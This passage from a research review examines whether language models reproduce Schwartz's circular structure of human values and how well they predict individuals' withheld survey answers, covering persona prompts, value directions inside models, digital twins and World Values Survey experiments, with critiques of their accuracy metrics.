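| Prompt | What the model learned about the person | Mismatch with the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Name | A title and surname | 0.12 to 0.71 |
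| Demographic | Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Persona | A short description that the model had written | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value anchor | One important value | 0.10 to 0.23 |

Only the value anchor worked well with every model. To find out why, Rozen and colleagues averaged the scores by each value's distance from the named value. In five of the six models, the scores fell and rose around the circle roughly like a sine wave, with the lowest scores opposite the named value. The prompt never mentioned the other eighteen values, so these models filled them in much as the human pattern would suggest.

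With most of the prompts, the models also ranked the values much as people do on average, often with a rank correlation above .8. But the scores themselves sometimes differed greatly from people's. When prompted with value anchors, GPT-4 had an average centred score of −2.14 for dominance, compared with −1.40 among people, and +0.98 for concern for nature, compared with −0.10.

The models may also exaggerate how strongly the values are related. If each imaginary person's scores followed a perfect wave peaking at the named value, and the named values were spread evenly over a circle of ten, neighbouring values would correlate .81 across these people and opposite values −1. The averages in the Israeli table were .20 and −.31. Real model answers are noisier than a perfect wave, but a good match between maps can't show whether they are noisy enough to bring the correlations down to human levels.

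Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, repeated the exercise with seven open models and the PVQ-40. The models' similarity scores ranged from .71 to .88, where 1 is a perfect match. The measure stretches or shrinks the model's map to fit the human one, so it ignores the overall strength of the pattern.

According to earlier research, up to 53 per cent of people have no single dominant value, so a prompt about someone who "greatly values power" does not fit many people. Using answers given without any value prompt to represent this group produced the best match, but it raised the average similarity only from .79 to .83.

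One of their comparisons is closer to the task of extrapolation, since a model that has to predict a real person's values usually has no label naming them. They showed the model a completed PVQ instead of naming a value, then gave it questionnaires about behaviour, such as donating to charity. The resulting correlations between values and behaviour matched the human pattern less well than when the prompt named the value (.42 on average, compared with .59). Some models did better than others, but on the whole they made better use of an explicit label than of forty answers that implied it.

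### Questionnaires and ordinary replies

The models may produce the circle partly because they recognise the questionnaire. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' PVQ answers with how likely they were to give each of five possible replies to 104 real requests for advice or conversation. Earlier research had established which replies appealed to people with which values.

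A model's ranking of values on the PVQ-40 correlated .74 with its ranking on the PVQ-21, but only .31 with the ranking implied by its replies. On the questionnaires, models gave similar scores to items that measure the same value, but this consistency disappeared in the replies. It also weakened when the researchers reworded the questionnaire items to make the values less obvious.

Describing a person's demographic group had a similarly limited effect. It shifted the models' questionnaire answers in the direction of real group differences but did not shift their replies that way. People's questionnaire scores, however, did predict which replies they identified with. A model could therefore fill in a believable questionnaire as Noor and still give advice that doesn't reflect her values.

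### Sorting statements instead of rating them

A model that rates statements can rate all of them as important. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a stricter method, the Q-sort, in which people sort statements into columns that each hold a set number of statements. Thirty-five people sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, and the top column held only eight. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and the researchers divided each ranking into columns of the same sizes.

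The match with the human structure was weak. The correlation between the human and model maps was at most .37 for the positions of statements and at most .18 for the distances between them.

These low figures are poor evidence that models have not learned the circle. The human map reflects differences between 35 people, but each model's map reflects differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, which didn't ask the model to answer as an imaginary person. Some models gave the same order every time, which left no differences to map. The statements also cover the circle unevenly, with 42 about the welfare of all people, one about pleasure, and none about excitement or wealth.

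The experiment shows that a model's own ranking can depend so much on the wording of the instructions that it means little. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated only .10 at the lower temperature and .30 at the higher one.

### Value directions inside a model

Another approach is to look for the circle in a model's internal workings. As it processes text, a language model represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied Qwen2.5-7B, in which each list has 3,584 numbers.

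The researchers collected the model's replies to users' questions, and a second model labelled whether each reply expressed a given value, such as security. To get a "direction" for security, they averaged the first model's internal numbers for the replies that expressed it and subtracted the average for those that didn't. Adding a value's direction to the model's internal numbers while it answered the PVQ in English raised the model's score for that value by about two points on average, so the directions affect the values the model expresses.

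Han and colleagues calculated each direction twice, once from ordinary replies and once from replies written under an instruction to prioritise the value. They then extracted what the two versions had in common, which left one direction for each of the ten values. Principal component analysis, which summarises many dimensions with a few, showed that two dimensions captured 72.5 per cent of the variance among the ten directions. Two dimensions would capture only about 22 per cent if the directions were unrelated, so the values are related inside the model.

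But points on a flat surface can be in any order. Han and colleagues therefore measured how well the layout fitted the theoretical circle, with 1 as a perfect fit, and compared it with two kinds of chance result:

| Model | The ten value directions | Random directions | Shuffled value names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | .29 | .23 | .17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | .24 | .24 | .17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .25 | .25 | .17 |

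The value directions fit the circle better than shuffled names in all three models, but clearly better than random directions in only one. The fit was better for the four higher-order groups, at .60 to .71, though random directions also scored .53 to .56. Han and colleagues conclude that the shared directions recover the human structure, but their figures support a rough grouping of similar values better than the full circle. The figures also describe how the model represents values in general, not what it can infer about one user.

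### Which values models confuse

A model also has to recognise values in what a person writes. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested this with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten values. Across twenty models, the first choice was correct 68 per cent of the time, and the correct value was in the top three 89 per cent. Natural messages would probably be harder, because the researchers kept only texts that two other models had labelled identically.

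In 51 per cent of the errors, the models chose a neighbour of the correct value, about twice the 24 per cent expected from how often they used each label. They chose an opposite value in only 6 per cent. This fits the circle, but neighbouring values are also similar in meaning, and people find them hard to tell apart. Two human judges chose the same value for only 62 per cent of the texts.

Some of the confusions ran mainly in one direction:

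| Value in the text | Value the models chose | How often | How often the reverse happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 30% | 3% |
| Conformity | Security | 17% | 2% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 14% | 2% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18% | 15% |

In a typical error of the first kind, a model classified a demand for justice for everyone as kindness towards particular people. Such errors go more often in one direction than the other, so they don't cancel out when a system adds up many messages. Across all the texts, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0.

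These errors could also make a person look more consistent than they are. If a system reads some of a woman's remarks about justice as kindness, her benevolence score will rise with her universalism score, even if she has little interest in looking after the people around her. Part of the circular pattern in the system's scores would then come from its mistakes.

### Steering advice towards a person's values

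A model given someone's complete value profile can try to give advice that fits it. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) took the PVQ-RR answers of 959 Americans from a separate study and chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. They also created 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict.

For each scenario, their system estimates which values are relevant and multiplies each one's relevance by the user's score for it. It then tells the model to emphasise the two values with the highest results and play down relevant values that the user ranks low. Some versions also adjust the model's internal numbers, much as Han and colleagues did, or train the model further for each value.

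Another language model rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed the relevant values. Poole and Jahanbakhsh then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's own scores:

| What the advice was based on | Rank correlation with the user's profile |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | .13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | .13 |
| The full value profile | .29 |
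| Selected values only | .37 |
| Selected values and adjusted internal numbers | .48 |
| Selected values and extra training | .52 |

Selecting the relevant values clearly helped. Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to express, perhaps because the models' training favours caution and concern for others. GPT-4's unusually low scores for dominance fit this explanation.

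Human readers noticed a smaller difference. In a separate check of the version that used only the selected values, 51 people rated those values at 4.62 out of 6 in the personalised advice and 4.44 in the ordinary advice. Their average rating of the other relevant values was almost the same for both. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expected steering towards one value to strengthen its neighbours and weaken its opposites. The average doesn't show whether this happened, because gains and losses could have cancelled out.

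Poole and Jahanbakhsh state that their "goal is not to predict user choices", and the experiment could not have tested this. The system already had the user's scores on every value that counted towards the result, so it had nothing to infer about the user. The people who supplied the profiles also never said what they would do in the scenarios.

Suppose Noor has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her sick father. The system is given her answers, which rank benevolence highly, so it stresses her father's needs and gets a good score. That score doesn't show that Noor would stay, or that the system could have inferred how she ranks benevolence from her other answers. To test that inference, researchers would have to remove her benevolence answers before the system chose which values to emphasise.

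### Imaginary people who are too consistent

A model that reproduces the circle may still fail to predict a person's unstated values. The circle is an average pattern with many exceptions, and a model that follows it too closely will make predictions that are too extreme.

Suppose two neighbouring values correlate .20 among real people, as in the Israeli table, and a model knows only one of a person's scores. The model predicts the other score by multiplying the known one by some number b. With all scores in standard deviations from the average, and r for the true correlation, the average squared error is

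1 − r² + (b − r)².

| Prediction for someone one standard deviation above average on the known value | b | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| The average, as for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Slightly above average | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Moderately above average | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| What a perfect circle implies | 0.81 | 1.33 |

The model in the last row gets the direction of the relationship right but overestimates its strength, and its errors are a third larger than if it had used no information about the person. Its across-person correlation would still be .20, the same as in the two rows above, so correlations alone would not reveal the overestimate.

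Evidence that models exaggerate such patterns comes from questionnaires about work. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models descriptions of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 questions as those employees. The models got the direction of most relationships right but made the simulated employees' answers too coherent. The average correlation between questions was typically .36 for the models, compared with .25 for the 100 people they were imitating.

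Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained regressions on the models' answers and used them to make predictions about real employees. The average R² was −0.14, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Regressions trained on real people's answers reached 0.28. Exaggerated correlations probably explain only part of this, since other errors in the simulated answers can also make R² negative. Neither telling the models to avoid bias nor showing them examples of real answers closed the gap between simulated and real answers. The exaggeration may be smaller or larger when the questions are about values.

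Researchers can correct predictions that are too extreme by moving them towards the average, if they have enough real answers to work out how far. The corrected predictions would still miss whatever is specific to a person. In the Israeli estimate, the circle explained only about a sixth of the variance, even with nine known values. A mountain guide might care a great deal about both excitement and safety. Given only his interest in excitement, a model using the circle will predict that he cares less than most people about safety. To correct this, it would need other information, such as how often he turns clients back when the weather changes.

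## Experiments in which AI predicts a person's withheld answers

A long survey can supply much of what a single stated value leaves out. Several research teams have given language models dozens or hundreds of a real person's answers and had the models predict the person's answers to other questions. These experiments test extrapolation directly, although few of the withheld questions are about Schwartz's values.

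### Answers from the World Values Survey

*Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) introduces IndieValueCatalog, a test built from the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about subjects such as religion, politics and trust. The test covers 253 questions and 93,279 respondents. The survey's questions came in many formats, so the researchers rewrote every possible answer as a plain statement, such as "I feel very secure these days".

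The researchers set aside 800 people with a balanced mix of backgrounds for testing. For each person, a model read up to 200 statements the person had chosen, then picked their likely answers to 39 other questions on 13 topics. The team repeated this with three different sets of 39 questions and averaged the results. In the broad version of the test, "agree" and "agree strongly" counted as the same answer, which left two options for most questions. The finer version kept such answers separate and had an average of 3.7 options per question.

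| Predictor | Information used | Correct, broad answers | Correct, finer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | Nothing about the person | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o | Demographic facts | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o | 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | Other people's answers | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Copying the most similar respondents | 200 answers, plus other people's answers | 73.7% | 59.5% |
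| Llama-3.1-8B after training on the survey | 200 answers, plus other people's answers | 74.7% | 60.6% |

Even with 200 of a person's answers, GPT-4o did slightly worse than a predictor that gave everyone the most common answer. So did the other nine models tested in 2024 without training for the task. The best of those nine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 64.7 per cent on the broad answers. On the finer answers, GPT-4o scored 13 points below the predictor and did worse with 200 answers than with demographic facts alone.

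The comparison slightly disadvantages GPT-4o, because it didn't have the data from many other respondents needed to find the most common answer. With no information about the person, it was already ten points behind, so it predicted typical answers poorly. The 200 answers then added nearly nine points, so it did learn something from them.

The model may have learned more about countries than about individuals. The table's baseline is the most common answer worldwide, and Jiang and colleagues give no separate baseline for each country, so a model can score above the baseline by inferring where someone lives and predicting the answer common there. Both the trained model and the copying method could have benefited from this.

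The effect of personal information varied greatly by topic. On religion, GPT-4o's score rose from 37 per cent with no personal information to 73 per cent with 200 answers. On economic values it stayed at 58 per cent, and on happiness it fell slightly, from 80 to 79 per cent. The survey has twelve questions about religion, and each round withheld only a few, so the model usually had the answers to most of the others. Someone who attends services every week probably believes in God, and a model can predict that without any general theory of values. A test of extrapolation between values would have to withhold all the answers on a topic.

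Training on 1,600 examples for each question raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 54.3 to 74.7 per cent on the broad answers. The much simpler copying method finds the respondents who share the most answers with the person and takes their majority answer. With only 1,600 other people to choose from, it scored 70.4 per cent, so the language model made better use of limited data. But with everyone available, copying came within a percentage point of the trained model, even though it only counts matching answers and doesn't use the meaning of the questions.

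### Differences between regions

Before training, Llama-3.1-8B was most accurate for people in Oceania and least accurate for people in South America. Training narrowed this gap, raising accuracy by 18.2 points in South America, 14.4 in North America and 12.5 in Oceania. Jiang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varied between groups defined by 13 characteristics, such as income and age. Training reduced the average standard deviation from 2.97 to 2.22 points. One version of GPT-4o and the larger Llama-3.1-70B were both 63.7 per cent accurate overall, but their standard deviations were 2.87 and 1.94 points.

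A model may predict answers more accurately in one region because people there agree more, rather than because it understands them better. All the respondents from Oceania lived in New Zealand, and their answers were more alike than those from other continents. If 80 per cent of people in one country and 50 per cent in another choose the same answer, a model that always picks that answer will be 30 percentage points more accurate in the first country. To test whether agreement explains the gap, researchers would have to compare the model's accuracy in each region with the accuracy of always guessing that region's most common answer.

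The team also trained a separate model on each continent's data. These models usually did best or second best on their own continent, but the North American one was the most accurate for South America and the European one for Africa. A model trained on all the continents did at least as well as the local ones everywhere. So much of how answers relate to each other carries over from one region to another, and training on varied data seems to help more than training on data from one place.

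### Digital twins in new studies

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that receives one person's data and answers questions as that person. Twin-2K-500, a widely used source of such data, contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

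Each twin was GPT-4.1 given all of one person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text. The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, as a fraction of the answer scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, missing by one point gives an accuracy of 0.833. They also calculated across-person correlations. The last column below shows these converted into the chance of correctly saying which of two people gave the higher answer.

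| What the model knew | Accuracy | Across-person correlation | Chance of ordering two people correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | .20 | 56% |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | .15 | 55% |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | .08 | 53% |
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | .00 | 50% |

The correlation of .08 without personal data comes from studies that showed different people different versions of a question, so a model's answers could vary with the version even when it had no data about the person.

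Adding all the personal data improved accuracy by only 0.014, or less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. The improvement over demographic facts alone was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation improved, so the twins captured something about individuals, but a correlation of .20 explains only 4 per cent of the variation between people.

Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics predicts 3 for both, and one with full data predicts 3 and 5. Both models miss each rating by one point, but only the one with full data ranks the two people correctly. Correct ranking isn't enough for an AI system that has to act for one person, because it needs that person's actual answer.

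The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion and suggest that a better twin would match the human spread. Matching it makes sense for simulating a population, but a weak predictor of individuals makes smaller errors by staying close to the average, as the example of the over-consistent imaginary people showed. With a correlation of .20, matching the human spread would give an average squared error of 1.60, compared with 1.00 for predicting the average for everyone.

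The twins' answers were closer to those of the demographics-only model than to those of the real people. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign of stereotyping, meaning that the twins relied heavily on demographics. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two cautious predictors will stay near the average and therefore near each other. Accuracy was nearly identical with and without the other personal data, which is better evidence that the twins relied on demographics.

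The twins predicted answers about personality and reasoning more accurately than answers about politics, and they were less accurate when one answer was more socially respectable than the others. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Moderates may be easier to predict partly because their answers are often near the middle of a scale, where cautious guesses also tend to be.

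### What "85 per cent" and "88 per cent" mean

Two earlier experiments reported results that sound much better. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, the agents predicted participants' answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers when they took the survey again. In the first test of Twin-2K-500, Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported a comparable figure of 88 per cent on 88 withheld questions.

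Each figure is the model's accuracy divided by how accurately people repeated their own answers about two weeks later, not the share of answers the model got right. In the Twin-2K-500 test, the model's accuracy was 72 per cent, so people must have repeated their own answers with about 82 per cent accuracy.

Dividing by retest accuracy allows for noise, but it also makes predictors without personal data look better. Suppose that people in Peng and colleagues' new studies would also have repeated their answers with 0.82 accuracy. The twins with full data would then reach 91 per cent of retest accuracy, the model with no personal data 90 per cent, and random answers 77 per cent. A result of 88 per cent therefore means little unless we know how a predictor without personal data would score on the same questions. The first Twin-2K-500 test did not compare the twins with a demographics-only model.

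Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, cite later figures from Park's team that compare the interview-based agents with agents given only demographics. The agents reached 83 per cent of retest accuracy with interviews, 86 per cent with interviews and survey answers, and 74 per cent with demographics alone. The interviews thus closed about a third of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers raised this to nearly half. On economic games, where people make choices about money, the agents reached only 66 per cent.

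Park's team reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues did, but calculated them across questions for each participant. A model can achieve high profile correlations of this kind largely by knowing what most people answer. The interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how often the interviews had already covered the subject of a test question. If an interviewee explains why she distrusts the government, a model that later predicts her distrust is summarising what she said more than extrapolating from it.

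A different problem with the Twin-2K-500 test is that many of its withheld questions come from famous experiments on biases in judgement, which the models' training data probably describes. In their own studies, Peng and colleagues found that digital twins strongly favoured preselected options, as people tend to, in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. The twins may have reproduced the published result without predicting anything about the person.

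Reports of small average errors need the same care. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o twins of 88 online workers were off by an average of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale. Chan and colleagues call this a high degree of accuracy, but they give no baseline. The average error fell to 0.97 on the half of the questions where the model was most confident, but that could just be because people agree more on those questions.

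### Whether newer models do better

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced, and there seems to be no published rerun of IndieValueCatalog with 2026 models. Peng and colleagues repeated their digital twin studies with several other models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off still produced the highest correlation, .23. A summary a tenth as long as the full data worked about as well.

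Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, reran the original Twin-2K-500 questions on six models, including the newer Gemma 4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. Accuracy ranged from 67.8 to 72.0 per cent, no real improvement on the 71.7 per cent of the first test. Across-person correlations were mostly below .30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than those from random answers. Profile correlations were medium to large, so the same models would look much better if judged by those alone.

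Models also predicted people's answers to personality questionnaires. The relevance of the information they were given mattered more than the amount. Predictions from a selection of personality-related answers were nearly as good as predictions from everything known about the person, while predictions from demographics alone were worse. If values work the same way, a few well-chosen questions about values might be more useful than hundreds about other things.

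When Zhang and Ma adjusted the twins' answers to have the same distribution as people's, the across-person correlations fell, which supports the point that copying the human spread doesn't improve individual predictions. The twins' answers often reflected the underlying traits more strongly than people's did, and neither questionnaire had full metric invariance between twins and humans, so a twin's personality score may not mean quite the same as a person's.

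In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) tried to improve predictions from the same data in November 2026. They used two small versions of GPT-5.4 and 100 people from Twin-2K-500. They gave the model three profiles of each person, covering background, way of making decisions, and preferences, instead of the raw answers. This raised accuracy by 1.27 points with one model and 1.19 with the other.

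Most of the gain came from the preferences profile, which covered traits such as budget, attitude to risk and willingness to pay. It helped mainly with questions about whether someone would buy a product at a given price. The questionnaire's 24 items about values went into the background profile, so the result provides little evidence about values in Schwartz's sense. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar limit. Its method worked for new people and new products in the pricing task, but there is no evidence that it works for other kinds of question.

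Kinzinger and Hartmann's own experiment is the main counter-example to these weak results. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, and gave three open models 38 demographic facts and up to 728 other answers for each of 500 people. The models then predicted the answers to 183 withheld questions. With the best combination of model and settings, the across-person correlation rose from .30 with demographics alone to .59 with all the data. At .59, the predictions explain 35 per cent of the variance between people and put two people in the right order about 70 per cent of the time.

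This shows that language models can distinguish individuals well when the data allow it. The choice of questions probably explains part of the difference from Peng and colleagues' .20. Kinzinger and Hartmann withheld questions at random from a single year's survey, so many were closely related to questions whose answers the models could see, even after they removed near-duplicates. More than a fifth of the withheld questions were about migration and integration, and many others were about housing, jobs or income. Someone's occupation and salary, for example, reveal a lot about their working hours. Only seven of the 183 questions were about attitudes, values or personality, so the average of .59 would hardly have changed even if the models had failed on all seven.

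Adding more answers improved the correlation much more than it improved accuracy, as in Peng and colleagues' studies. Starting with the answers that vary most between people made no detectable difference compared with adding answers in random order. The team did not test choosing answers for their relevance to the withheld question, which helped in Zhang and Ma's study.

Text that people have written gives models less information about them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict personality scores from such text and looked separately at people with unusually high or low scores. Many models had small average errors only because their predictions stayed close to the population average or to their own default answers. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, and only for some traits. Checking people with extreme scores is a good way to detect a predictor that always guesses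 near the middle, and it would work equally well for values.

### Survey questions relabelled as Schwartz values

IndieValueCatalog could provide a very large test of the value circle, but researchers would first have to decide which of Schwartz's values each question measures, because the survey sorts its questions by topic, such as corruption or migration.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare the values of 106 language models with those of about 95,000 survey respondents. They did not try to predict withheld answers. They had five models independently decide which of Schwartz's ten values each survey question reflects, and they used the majority's choice as the label. For the question of how important friends are in a person's life, all five chose stimulation and conformity.

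That result is strange because benevolence is the obvious value for a question about friends, and stimulation and conformity are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Zhang and colleagues treat unanimous votes as the most trustworthy, but models trained on similar text can all make the same mistake, so their agreement shows that the labels are repeatable, not that they are correct.

Such labels can distort the circle. In the team's scoring, someone who calls friends "very important" gets the highest mark towards both stimulation and conformity. Suppose each value score is an average of ten otherwise unrelated questions. Sharing one question would make the two scores correlate .10, although the theory predicts a negative correlation. In a prediction test, a researcher who withheld the stimulation score but showed the model the conformity answers would also reveal one of the answers that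 make up the withheld score.

Another weakness of the scores is that the formula doesn't correct for people's average ratings. Zhang and colleagues identified five types of people. One type, which they call the "Quiet Conformist", makes up 24 per cent of respondents and scores low on all ten values, including conformity. Some of these people may just avoid the top of answer scales.

Giving several hundred people both the survey questions and the PVQ would test the labels better than having human experts check them. Researchers could then drop questions whose correlations with the PVQ scores don't follow the circle, or that fit two distant values equally well.

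### What the circle itself contributes

None of these experiments isolates how much the circle contributes to the predictions. The trained model and the copying method in IndieValueCatalog can use any patterns in people's answers, including those unrelated to Schwartz's theory. Twin-2K-500 includes questions about values, but the twins receive all the answers to them as background information, so the experiment doesn't test whether a twin can infer some of those answers from the others.

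The studies that do use Schwartz's questionnaire also cannot show whether knowing one value helps a model infer another. Poole and Jahanbakhsh gave their system each person's complete value profile, and the model that Yun and colleagues used predicted PVQ answers from chats alone.

An experiment could isolate the circle by keeping the number of visible values the same and changing where on the circle they come from. To predict how much people value stimulation, a model might see their answers for just two other values. In the idealised circle described earlier, with h² at 0.3, the best possible predictions would explain these shares of the variance:

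| Visible values | Position relative to stimulation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism and self-direction | Neighbours | 11% |
| Power and benevolence | Roughly at right angles | 2% |
| Conformity and security | Far side | 11% |

The model would also need the person's average rating on the values that are neither visible nor withheld, to allow for how they use the answer scale. The 959 completed questionnaires used in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study would be enough for this, because the shares in the table correspond to correlations of about .33 and .15, and the random error in a correlation with 959 people is about .03.

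The most revealing test is predicting a person's answers about stimulation from their answers about conformity and security, which are on the opposite side of the circle, because the two sets of questions sound very different. A model that predicts well from neighbouring values but poorly from opposite ones has learned which values are similar but not which ones conflict.
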